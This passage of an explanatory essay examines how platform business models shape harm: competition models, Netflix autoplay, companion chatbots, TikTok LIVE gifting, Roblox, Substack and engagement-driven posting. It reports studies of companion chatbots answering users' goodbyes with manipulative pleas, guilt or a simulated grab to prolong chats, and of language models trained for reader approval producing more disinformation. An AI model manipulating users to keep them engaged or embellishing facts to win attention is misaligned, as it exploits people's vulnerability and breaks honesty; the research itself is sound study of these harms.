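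An optional setting also does little to reduce competition among users. A teenager who hides the counts on her own screen knows her classmates can still compare theirs. A small tax on use has a similar weakness, because each person decides alone. Someone who would need to be paid $55 to quit TikTok while others stay won't quit to avoid a $10 charge, even if she would be glad if everyone quit.

A larger network can either worsen addiction or reduce it. *Addiction to a Network* (Gilo, Porat and Tsodikovich, 2023) models well-informed people who are harmed by other users' accumulated consumption and also pushed by it to consume more. A larger network worsens their addiction if each addition to that total does less harm than the last, but reduces it if the harm accelerates steeply enough.

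### How a rival can make the feed worse

In Banchio and colleagues' model of competing platforms, trying to reduce harm by introducing a less harmful rival can backfire. An incumbent and an entrant each choose how much of their feed is harmful. Users compare the two and join one or neither. If both feeds are equally harmful, everyone prefers the incumbent, which may have better data or more members.

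Revenue rises with the time users spend. As in the monopoly case, only the rational users take the harm into account when they decide where to go, though the naive ones suffer just as much. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Banchio and colleagues work through a numerical example. With one set of their parameters, the formulas simplify to:

- time each user spends on the incumbent = 6 + 2h
- true value of the incumbent to a user = 10 − 15h + h²
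- true value of the entrant to a user = 3.25 − 18h + h²

The units are arbitrary, and joining neither platform is worth zero. Without a rival, the incumbent can raise h to about 70% before rational users would prefer not to join. If a rival enters, its best offer is a completely clean feed, worth 3.25, and the incumbent must reduce h to about 46% to be sure of matching it.

Suppose 10 out of 100 users are rational. The incumbent can keep all 100, or give up on the rational users and show the other 90 only harmful content.

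| Incumbent's choice | Harmful share | Users kept | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone, with no rival | 70% | 100 | 740 |
| Keep everyone, against a clean rival | 46% | 100 | 693 |
| Keep only the naive users | 100% | 90 | 720 |

A monopolist keeps everyone because that yields 740, while losing the rational users would yield 720. Once the entrant arrives, keeping everyone could yield only 693, so the incumbent does better by letting the rational users go. The naive users stay, and their feed gets worse because the threat of rational users leaving had restrained the platform and protected them without their knowing it.

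The rational users gain little from moving. When the incumbent's feed is entirely harmful, the entrant has no decent alternative to compete with. It can raise its own harmful share to about 18%, where joining is worth no more to rational users than staying offline. But the incumbent can then win them back with a feed just under 70% harmful, so neither platform can settle on one harmful share. In equilibrium, both choose their shares at random within limits. The formulas imply that the incumbent shows only harmful content about 95% of the time and otherwise a feed between 60% and 70% harmful.

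With other mixes of users, competition does no harm or even helps. If only 5 of the 100 users are rational, the incumbent ignores them with or without a rival, so the entrant makes nobody better or worse off. If 20 are rational, they are too many to lose, so the incumbent keeps everyone with a feed that is 46% harmful, where a monopolist would have chosen 70%. In this example, the range in which competition does harm runs from about 8% rational users to between 13% and 14%.

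Banchio and colleagues prove more generally that, for any given set of user preferences, users are better off in an equilibrium where they all join the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant. The threat of leaving protects users, and this protection weakens once rational users actually leave. Users do best when the platforms are equally good and enough users are rational, because both platforms can then end up showing no harmful content.

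Helping a weak rival can therefore reduce or increase harm, depending on how much the rival improves. In a simulation with 10% rational users, small improvements to the entrant's harmless content make the incumbent slightly reduce the harmful share of its feed. Past a certain point, the incumbent stops trying to keep every user, and both feeds become much more harmful. Raising the number of rational users from 10 to 20 in the worked example would improve the feed, but it would also give the incumbent the whole market.

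Even a lenient-looking limit on harmful content can prevent the damage. If a regulator capped the harmful share at 80%, keeping only the 90 naive users would bring the incumbent 684 units of time, less than the 693 from keeping everyone. The incumbent could then settle at a harmful share of 46%, far below the cap.

Banchio and colleagues find that their main results hold if people use both platforms or if network effects are present. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that users leaving the incumbent can still make everyone worse off if platforms charge prices. Personalisation may be a bigger complication, because they assume that a platform can't tell rational users from naive ones. If it could, it might show each group a different feed, and the rational users would no longer protect the naive ones.

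Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive services gives another reason why competition can harm users, even if all users foresee the harm. In their model, people can join several services but have limited attention to divide between them. If someone has three free hours in the evening, a single service might get all three without being especially addictive. If there are two services, each can take time from the other by becoming harder to put down. When both do this, they may still get an hour and a half each, but the user is left with apps that are more addictive. A flat fee would remove much of this motive.

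### The case for more competition

Cooper and Arnao blame harmful design on too little competition. They argue that because users don't pay, a dominant platform can't profit by raising its price to them, so it tries to increase what advertisers will pay. The company can neglect users' experience because few of them have a good alternative. If there were many real substitutes, platforms would have to design their feeds around what people want. Some people who now avoid social media might join, because nearly every feed available now works by predicting engagement.

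TikTok's rise complicates this argument because it was a large and successful new competitor, and Instagram and YouTube responded with similar video feeds. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok changed how platforms find engaging content without changing the goal of engagement, and that its competitors also depend on advertising. This is reasonable, but it suggests that more rivals of the same kind would not help much. Their proposals go beyond breaking up large companies and include requiring platforms to work with each other, letting outside firms supply the feed, and regulating manipulative design directly.

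Traps also weaken the case for relying on competition. A student who stays on Instagram because her friends are there won't move alone to a better app. Bursztyn and colleagues say it isn't obvious that splitting the market among more platforms would free people like her, and the fear of missing out could spread across more apps. Requiring platforms to work with each other might help more, since she could leave without losing touch with her friends. In Banchio and colleagues' model, though, such a requirement would also reduce the incumbent's advantage, and whether that helps depends on how many users are rational.

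The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Banchio and colleagues also find that competition works well between equal platforms with enough rational users. The share needed depends on how much longer a harmful feed holds people's attention. In the worked example, a wholly harmful feed holds them only about 15% longer than the feed that keeps everyone, so it is enough for 14% of users to be rational. If it held them twice as long, the incumbent would give up on rational users unless they made up at least half of all users. If 60% of users have self-control problems, which is the upper estimate, and all of them are naive, the remaining 40% would be more than enough in the first case but too few in the second.

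## What happens on services that earn from subscriptions, gifts and purchases?

A subscription service needs its customers not to cancel. A service that sells virtual goods may depend on a few heavy spenders, so it gains by finding them and getting them to spend more. A marketplace that keeps a share of each sale gains from whatever sells, even if the item hurts people who never buy anything.

Real services often mix these incentives, and some of them sell advertising as well.

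| Service | Who pays | What the company keeps | What earns it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | Subscribers | The monthly fee | Fewer cancellations |
| Companion chatbots | Subscribers and buyers of extras; on some apps, advertisers too | The fees and ad revenue | Users who stay attached |
| TikTok LIVE | Viewers who send gifts to people streaming video | Up to half the price of each gift | More and larger gifts |
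| Roblox | Players who buy Robux | What remains after it pays developers | More players who spend, and more spending by each |
| Substack | Readers of paid newsletters | About 10% of each subscription | More paid subscriptions |

### Autoplay and the monthly fee

Netflix earns no more from a subscriber who watches for an extra hour, except on the cheaper plan with ads that it introduced in 2022. Its recommendation system still learns from what people play, how long they watch and what they give a thumbs-up. Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) that the company uses these signals as proxies for whether people will stay subscribed in the long term.

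A test with more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025 measured the effect of two months of routine improvements. One group kept the old system, while the other received each change as Netflix released it. The second group watched for 0.37% longer, or about 11 seconds a day for someone who normally watches 50 minutes. If every two months brought a similar gain, viewing would rise by a little over 2% a year.

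The extra viewing seems to have been about as satisfying as the rest. People with the newer system gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, though they gave one to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played, perhaps because they tried titles they would otherwise have skipped. Aridor and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone lost sleep or wished they had stopped earlier, but their results give little sign that Netflix was keeping people longer by making the service worse.

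Autoplay is a more direct way to prolong viewing. When an episode ends, Netflix starts the next one after five seconds unless the viewer stops it. The company presents this as a convenience. Since 2020 it has let subscribers turn autoplay off, though only from a web browser. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes a test in which 38 regular American viewers turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days while another 38 left it on. The researchers compared both groups' viewing records with those from the previous six months.

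Turning autoplay off shortened the average session by nearly 18 minutes, from a usual length of just under an hour. It also reduced daily viewing by 21 minutes relative to the other group. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The study was short and had few participants, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

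It's also unclear how many viewers autoplay harms. Before the test, when all participants had autoplay on, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, but 62% were reluctant to let episodes play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had gone without autoplay planned to turn it back on, often because they disliked reaching for the remote, and about a third planned to keep it off. Netflix may leave autoplay on by default because it makes the service hard to stop watching or because many people like it. Either could help renewals, so the monthly fee gives Netflix little reason to find out which is true.

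### Chatbots that answer a goodbye with a plea

Companion apps sell conversation with a chatbot that plays a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Users often say goodbye before they leave, which signals that the app is about to lose their attention. People who close a video app give no such warning. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

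The researchers tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye by having an AI model play the user. The model exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. They counted a reply as manipulative if the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, pleaded emotional need, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

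| App | Manipulative replies | Carried ads | Sold premium extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Without Flourish, the average is 37.4%. Advertising can't fully explain that rate, since Replika and Character.ai carried no ads at the time. The three apps with ads averaged 43%, compared with 29% for those two, but one of the three was Chai, which had the lowest rate of any app except Flourish. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of ads from the apps' other differences.

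Flourish is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. It shows that a companion app can politely let people leave. But Flourish had a different purpose and also had nothing extra to sell, so we can't tell which of these explains how it treats people who leave.

The audit doesn't prove that the companies designed the replies, either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to a selection of popular characters, and a model playing a possessive lover may produce such replies without being told to prolong the chat. De Freitas and colleagues regard the replies as default behaviour because they appeared after only a few messages. Even if nobody planned them, a company that judged its chatbot by time spent would have little reason to remove them.

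In one experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it on a scale up to 100. A company that cared about cancellations might remove some of these replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further time in the chat | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
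|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint held people longest and made them no more likely to want to quit. Pleading held them for less than half as long and greatly increased their wish to quit. A company that tracked both time and renewals would therefore keep the hint and drop the pleading, so the threat of cancellation protects users from tactics they resent but not from those they hardly notice.

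Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger led some people to write back after the other replies. People who stayed weren't enjoying the conversation more. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. These were brief chats with an unfamiliar companion, and the intention to quit concerned a fictional company. A lonely subscriber who has talked to the same companion for two years might react differently.

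Companions can also prolong a conversation before the user tries to leave. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion he felt down, and after they talked about it, he said her words had helped. The conversation could have ended there, but the chatbot asked him to describe the better feeling too. When another user left for school, his companion asked to hear about his day that night. A good friend might do the same, so this sort of design is hard to identify as harmful from a transcript.

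### Gifts and the search for big spenders

TikTok sells advertising, but it also earns money directly from viewers of its livestreaming feature, LIVE. Much of what the public knows about this business comes from a lawsuit that Utah filed in June 2024. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025) quotes internal TikTok documents. The state obtained them by subpoena, according to The Star's *TikTok’s live video feature ‘groomed’ minors, Utah AG claims* (2025).

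Viewers buy coins for about a cent each and spend them on animated gifts for the host of a livestream, who can turn the gifts' value into cash. An ice cream cone costs one coin, while a lion costs 29,999 coins, or about $300, of which the host receives at most $150. Viewers who give more climb through up to 50 levels and unlock exclusive gifts. Hosts can also "battle" each other, which encourages their followers to give more.

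The number of hours in a day limits what an advertising platform can earn from one person. If it earned 20 cents an hour, it would need 750 hours of someone's attention to make the $150 that TikTok can make from a single lion gift. Someone who is lonely, drunk or very young could send several lions in an evening. Employees whom Utah quotes noted that TikTok limited gifts on ordinary videos to $500 a day but had no such limit on LIVE.

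Gifts can also make most of the audience matter less to a service's revenue. Suppose 1,000 people follow a stream. In one month, one of them spends $2,000 on gifts, nine spend $10 each and the others spend nothing. The biggest spender provides 96% of the gift revenue. If a new feature gets her to spend 10% more but drives away 50 of the free viewers, gift revenue rises by nearly 10%. If the service relied on ads instead, losing those viewers would probably reduce its revenue by about 5%. The effect is limited because big spenders usually want other people to see their gifts. Even so, a gift business can annoy many viewers and still earn more if it finds one more person who can't stop spending.

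Some big spenders are rich fans who enjoy themselves, and $2,000 on gifts may do them no more harm than $2,000 on concert tickets. But a rich fan and a compulsive buyer can have much the same record of frequent, large purchases, so a system that looks for likely spenders will find both. TikTok's safety staff wrote that soliciting gifts with promises exposed minors to an environment that "encourages addiction and impulsive purchasing of virtual items".

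Utah also cites a father who complained in September 2018 that his ten-year-old daughter had spent more than $10,000 on gifts. Utah dates the launch of TikTok LIVE to 2019, so she presumably used an earlier feature. If the company kept half of the money, it made as much from her as an advertising platform earning 20 cents an hour would make from 25,000 hours of viewing, or nearly three years of watching nonstop.

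Gifts also affect which streams get an audience. A ranking objective that includes gifts favours whatever attracts them, which on TikTok LIVE included sexual performances. In one internal document, TikTok staff observed that the LIVE algorithm "prefers feeds with gifts" and so "incentivizes sexual content". This could happen without anyone deciding to promote sexual content, just as giving comments more weight in a ranking can promote quarrels without the engineer intending it.

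Some of the performers on TikTok LIVE were children. In 2022, after Forbes reported on the sexual exploitation of teenagers on LIVE, TikTok ran an investigation called Project Meramec. The investigators found that 112,000 users whom TikTok classed as 13 to 15 had hosted streams in January 2022, when the minimum age for hosts was 16. According to Utah, they also counted a million gifts that month in what TikTok called "transactional gifting", much of it for sexual content. A gift can cost a cent or $300, so the total amount spent can't be worked out from the count.

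KSL's *Utah accuses TikTok of knowing about risks to children* reports that TikTok denies Utah's claims and points to its safety measures. TikTok has required users to be 18 to send or receive gifts since December 2019, and raised the minimum age for hosts to 18 in October 2022. Utah replies that children get past these rules by lying about their age. A judge has refused to dismiss the case, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Court Denies TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss*, but that doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. Utah chose which passages to quote, and a remark by one employee may not reflect the company's view. The count of underage hosts is stronger evidence because it comes from TikTok's own investigation.

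LIVE's large audience gave TikTok a reason to protect it besides gift revenue. About 17 million Americans watched LIVE every day in 2022. In a staff chat that February, one employee doubted that TikTok could restrict access much further because LIVE was "such a huge part of the strategy for the platform".

### Spending as a ranking signal on Roblox

Roblox openly uses players' spending to help decide which games to recommend. Its *Discovery* guide for game developers lists the signals that help a game reach more players. The most important are whether people play a game after seeing it, whether they leave within the first few minutes, how many days they play and for how long. The less important signals are whether they play with friends, how many meaningful sessions they have, how many days they spend Robux and how much they spend.

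The two spending signals reward different kinds of game. Suppose two games have 1,000 players each. In the first, every player spends the equivalent of $1 on one day. In the second, one player spends $1,000 in a day and nobody else spends anything. Average spending is $1 in both games, so the signal for the amount spent would be the same. The signal for spending days would be much higher for the first game, with an average of one day per player against 0.001. Roblox counts no more than 60 minutes of play per user, per game, per day, so a few children who play all night can't raise a game's average much. The guide lists no similar cap on spending.

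High spending may also be a sign that players love a game, but Roblox gives it less weight than playing time. Roblox's *Recommended For You Algorithm Improvements That Better Value Long-Term Retention* explains that the company's 2026 shift away from games that bring in money quickly involved measuring these signals over 28 days instead of 7. Roblox still sells Robux, so the shift shows that a company can change what its feed rewards without changing how it makes money. However, children may keep returning to a game for a month because it is good or because they find it hard to stop.

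Some of the harm people associate with Roblox has little to do with how it charges, because a free service with as many young children would also attract adults who want to reach them. Fortune (2024) reported on complaints that the company had put growth ahead of child safety, and noted that Turkey had just banned the platform over safety concerns. A Roblox executive told Fortune that the audience was getting older, with 58% of users over 13 compared with 48% in 2021, but that still left a very large number of young children.

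Average figures also don't show how far Roblox depends on heavy spenders. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 in GameAnalytics' *2025 Roblox Benchmark Report* (2025) work out at about five cents in bookings per hour of play. Most players pay nothing in a given month, so bookings per hour are far higher among those who do. The same average could come from many children buying a hat for their character or from a small number who spend hundreds of dollars.

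### A share of every sale

Substack lets writers charge for newsletters and keeps about 10% of what readers pay. It earns a little from every paid newsletter, whatever it contains, and doesn't need readers to scroll for hours or any one reader to spend thousands of dollars.

A Guardian investigation, republished in the Taipei Times (2026), found that Substack was making money from newsletters that promote Nazi ideology and antisemitism. One of them, NatSocToday, had 2,800 subscribers and charged $80 a year, though most of its posts were free. If one subscriber in 20 paid, the newsletter would take in $11,200 a year and Substack would keep $1,120.

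Substack's recommendation system can help extremist newsletters find readers. Platformer's *Why Substack is at a crossroads* argues that extremists on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube mostly posted for attention, because those platforms made it hard to earn money from their followers. On Substack, they can use recommendations to build an audience and then charge those readers. Insight Monitor (2024) found that Substack's recommendations linked Nazi newsletters to one another. It estimated that these newsletters might make millions of dollars a year in total, and that Substack probably made hundreds of thousands from them.

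Platformer's *Substack says it will remove Nazi publications from the platform* reports that Substack's co-founder Hamish McKenzie responded to earlier criticism in December 2023 by writing that "we don't like Nazis either", but that censoring their publications or cutting off their income would make the problem worse. The company then removed five of six newsletters that Platformer had flagged. McKenzie said that they had only about 100 active readers in total and no paid subscriptions, according to the Free Speech Project's *Substack decision to remove Nazi accounts leads to outcry over censorship*. This doesn't contradict the larger estimate, which covers many more newsletters.

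The commission, a few hundred thousand dollars, seems too small to explain Substack's policy. About 5 million people pay for newsletters on the platform. If each spent $50 a year, Substack's share would be $25 million, and the commission would be only 1% or 2% of that. McKenzie's stated belief in free expression, or a wish not to frighten other writers with stricter rules, may matter more.

A commission can also bring in money from crime. In 2021 TikTok began an internal inquiry, Project Jupiter, into suspicions that criminals were laundering money through LIVE. TikTok takes its share of a gift whether or not the buyer obtained the money legally. According to Utah, the company intended the size of that share to be its main deterrent. Employees quoted by the state doubted that losing half the money would stop launderers, and some noted that a criminal using a stolen credit card loses none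 of their own money.

### Comparing services that differ in everything else

Netflix is probably the best case for a flat fee. Its films and series have no public like counts or arguments in the comments, and two months of work on its recommendations added only seconds to the average viewer's daily viewing. This is roughly what economic theory predicts when subscribers don't care how active other subscribers are. But Netflix also chooses its own catalogue and doesn't let strangers broadcast to each other, so an adult couldn't use it to pay a child to undress, however Netflix made its money.

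Companion apps are easier to compare with each other because they sell similar products. Except for Flourish, the companion apps without ads still produced manipulative replies more than a quarter of the time. This is fairly good evidence that removing ads isn't enough, but it can't show how much removing them would help, because an app with ads may also attract younger users, offer different characters or run on a cheaper model.

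A convincing test of how advertising affects what a company builds would change only how people pay. Netflix has plans with and without ads, but its customers choose between them, and people who accept ads to save money may have more free time or different tastes. A company would have to assign new users to a plan at random, then let each version of the recommendation system develop separately for a year or more. If both groups received the same feed, the test would measure only how people respond to ads.

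## How does the reward of reach change what people post?

Unlike Netflix, a social network depends on what its users post. Those users can see roughly how well each post did, and many have a reason to want a bigger audience. A shop wants customers, a politician wants votes and a teenager wants her classmates' approval. If posts of a certain kind reach more people, some users will make more of that kind, whether or not the company pays them.

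This can make a feed worse even if nobody changes the ranking. Suppose 1,000 people each post once a day. At first 100 of the posts are angry, and the feed shows each angry post to twice as many people as a calm one. Each month, a tenth of the people who post calmly notice the difference and switch to angry posts.

| | Angry posts | Calm posts | Angry share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 18% |
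| After one month | 190 | 810 | 32% |
| After two months | 271 | 729 | 43% |

The rise from 18% to 43% comes entirely from people changing what they post. The platform then retrains its scoring model on readers' reactions to the angrier posts. The model might learn which sort of anger draws the most replies, and posters can copy that sort too. This feedback loop can stall if readers tire of angry posts or if few posters care enough about reach to change.

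Experiments on readers, whether run by platforms or outside researchers, would largely miss this effect because both test groups see posts from the same pool of users. If those users get angrier, both groups see angrier posts.

A platform can also deliberately use reach to reward creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a creator's total reward as π(X) + T, where X is the attention the creator gets, π(X) is the monetary value of that attention to the creator, and T is any direct payment. In this model, an advertising platform may profit from distorting its recommendations to give creators extra attention, because they then put in more effort. The platform still has this motive when it can pay creators directly. It may do best by combining extra attention with direct payments, and by reserving the payments for its most able creators.

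### What likes teach people to post

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues examined 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger's forcible removal from an overbooked plane. The researchers trained software to recognise moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user posted about 2–3% more outrage the next day.

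That is a small effect, and it was even smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what worked. The researchers also couldn't prove from the tweets that the likes caused the change, so they ran two experiments, with 240 participants in total, on an imitation of Twitter. In the first, participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. The outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often as they went on. Those who had first scrolled through a feed that was three-quarters outrage mostly chose outraged tweets from the start. But the researchers had given everyone an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn to post outrage for likes but doesn't measure how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

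Politicians seem to learn from engagement too. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (Formentin, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million tweets by British, Spanish and Greek members of parliament and found that engagement with their tweets influenced the tone of their later posts. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with negative messages, and government members to engagement with positive ones.

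Politicians may learn to be rude if they watch their likes, but polite if they watch their follower counts. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, describe earlier research on 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government. Uncivil tweets got more likes, and the politicians then posted more of them. But *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* found that incivility reduced the number of new followers for both Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Biden gained about 45,000 followers after days when his tweets were very civil, and about 11,000 after days when they were very uncivil.

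The evidence on hate speech is more mixed. Markowitz and Taylor analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the user's next post but more in the following week. Users may not have seen all their upvotes before they posted again, which could explain the delay. An earlier study of Gab, a similar network, found no significant link between likes on hateful posts and how toxic the same users' later posts were.

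### Paying people for what they post

In July 2023 Twitter, soon renamed X, began paying some users a share of the revenue from ads shown among the replies to their posts. This gave them a financial reason to start arguments. Kaplan and Gogarty (2023), of the campaign group Media Matters, found that nine right-wing figures whom they call misinformers had already earned more than $80,000 between them. Twitter had previously banned several of the figures they discuss, so those people presumably didn't start posting provocative material for the money.

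One X user, whose most viewed posts include celebrations of "white pride", told another campaign group, Check My Ads, that 10 million views earned them roughly $2,500, or about 25 cents per thousand views. The user also described constantly adjusting what they post. In April 2026 X said it was cutting payments to accounts that post clickbait. TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) argues that the company was penalising behaviour its own scheme had helped to reward.

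These cases show who got paid, but not what they would have posted without payment. TikTok allows a rough before-and-after comparison because in May 2023 it began paying creators for videos longer than a minute. *Conspiracy theories and where to find them on TikTok* (2024) compared random samples of 10,000 videos and found 39 long videos before the change and 103 after it. The share of videos about conspiracy theories stayed stable, so creators apparently responded to the payments by making longer videos without turning to conspiracy theories.

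Payment can also encourage useful work. The Chinese network Weibo paid users to write notes correcting misinformation. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) found that over 90 days, users wrote 139.5% more notes than expected without payment, and the number of active contributors was 70.9% higher than expected. The quality of the notes was almost exactly as expected. But the number of notes that Weibo displayed didn't clearly rise, so readers may not have seen many more corrections, and each note drew less engagement than expected.

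### Language models competing for readers

People post for many reasons at once, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate, but a language model can be trained solely to win readers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote social media posts about news articles. Another language model simulated twenty readers, who compared pairs of posts and chose the one they preferred. The researchers then trained each model on the winning posts and, in a second version, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. The experiment involved no advertisers and no platform that needed revenue.

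Qwen changed the most when it learned from the comments as well. The simulated readers preferred its posts to those of the untrained model about 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts that another language model judged to contain disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing, where the source article said at least 78.

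El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, instead of by a short biography. The change in disinformation varied widely:

| Model and training | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning posts only | +139% | −12% |
| Qwen, winning posts and comments | +189% | +77% |
| Llama, winning posts only | −15% | −25% |
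| Llama, winning posts and comments | −29% | −3% |
| Average | +71% | +9% |

Llama became more popular with both audiences while spreading less disinformation, so competing for readers doesn't always favour falsehood. The 189% figure is the most extreme of eight results, and it starts from a low base. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. They acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up facts, which simulated readers may not do.

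### A simulated network with nothing to sell

A network with neither ads nor a ranking algorithm is the hardest test of the view that advertising is to blame. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) modeled something close to one. They used a language model to simulate 500 users with backgrounds taken from an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, these users posted about the news, and reposted and followed each other.

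Three familiar problems appeared. About 92% of follows, calculated from the reported index, were between users on the same political side. The top 10% of users had 75–80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, and in one of the five runs it was almost zero.

Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these problems come from the way networks grow. People repost what provokes a reaction, their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, and the accounts they follow determine what they see next. Half of each feed in the basic network came from strangers, and the simulation favoured strangers' posts that already had many reposts, so the paper's description of this network as having no recommendation algorithm isn't quite right. A fairer test is the version that showed strangers'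 posts chronologically, one of six remedies the researchers tried.

| Remedy | Political separation | Inequality of attention | Link between partisanship and influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts first | Not reduced | Much lower | Stronger |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Little change | Lower | Little change |
| Favour posts from political opponents | Little change | Little change | Little change |
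| Favour empathetic and well-reasoned posts | Slightly lower | Slightly higher | Much weaker |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide users' biographies | Little change | Little change | Little change |

When strangers' newest posts came first, the most popular user averaged 56 followers, down from 203. Ranking by popularity therefore seems to have caused much of the inequality, but not the political separation. The link between partisanship and influence grew stronger, which is harder to explain. Larooij and Törnberg suggest extreme posts may stand out more in an unfiltered feed.

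How far this applies to people depends on how well language models imitate them. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, summarise research in which simulated users varied less than people and gave different results in repeated tests. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that conclusions about groups may not hold in real life if the simulated members are too alike. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites replications in which simulations exaggerated effects or produced patterns that didn't match the original findings.

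A language model playing a Republican might follow other Republicans more consistently than a real one would. It was probably also trained on a great deal of social media text, so it could reproduce how people behave on Twitter even in a network that has few of Twitter's features. Larooij and Törnberg found the same broad patterns with two other language models, but those were probably trained on similar text. Their own review of the method is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Simulations do sometimes match human behaviour. When Li and colleagues added news posts to simulated feeds, engagement with news rose, as it had in a study of real people.

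### Mastodon and Bluesky

Some real networks resemble the simulated one. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, carries no advertising and shows posts largely in chronological order. Bluesky lets users choose among feeds, and the default feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, according to *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026).

Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, measured which kinds of writing do well on X, Bluesky and Mastodon. He trained models to predict a post's likes and shares from its words alone, after adjusting for the author's follower count and the time of posting. The predictions were most accurate on Mastodon, where the correlation between predicted and actual engagement was 0.58, compared with about 0.3 on X and Bluesky. Since Mastodon relies least on ranking algorithms, this suggests that they are not the only reason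 wording affects engagement.

The wording that people shared differed considerably between the networks. On X, posts with insults and attacks on people's identity got more shares, while respectful or nuanced posts got fewer. Mastodon users shared more posts that contained reasoning and nuance, though insults had a small advantage there too. Bluesky users favoured neutral language. On X, likes rose with toxicity up to a moderate level and then fell. Insults had little connection with how many views a post got on X, so the reward for them may come more from users' sharing habits than from the ranking.

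These networks attract different people, so it is hard to credit their design for the differences. Nogara, Samieyan Sahneh and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky*, found little toxicity in early 2024, but most of the users they could classify leaned left. Attention on Bluesky was also uneven, even though the default feed was not ranked. After the network opened to the public, users in the study's data had about 20 followers on average, but the median user had four.

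*Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) avoids part of this problem by following people who joined Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Of their tweets, 5.49% were toxic, compared with 2.80% of their Mastodon posts, though they may have discussed different subjects on Mastodon or behaved better among strangers. But *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) found higher toxicity among Mastodon users than among users of Threads, which is Meta's rival to X and ranks its feed. Toxicity was very low on both Mastodon and Threads.

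Advertising therefore can't be the only reason people post to provoke. If X replaced its ads with a monthly fee but kept likes, reposts and follower counts, a politician could still learn which insults spread. The business model has more effect on the size of the reward. A company that earns money from ads among the replies has a reason to show argumentative posts to more people, and X also gave the people who wrote them a share of the money. Ending those payments would remove one reason to start a quarrel, but probably not the main one for someone who wants votes or status.

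## What have experiments shown about engagement ranking and harm?

An experiment can show what a feed does to its users by giving randomly chosen users of one platform a different feed from everyone else. Comparing platforms such as X and Mastodon can't show this, because they attract different people. Companies constantly run such experiments as A/B tests but publish few of the results. Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, so most ask volunteers to install a browser extension that hides or reorders posts before they see them. These extensions only work on computers, while most social media use happens on phones.

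### Hiding toxic posts

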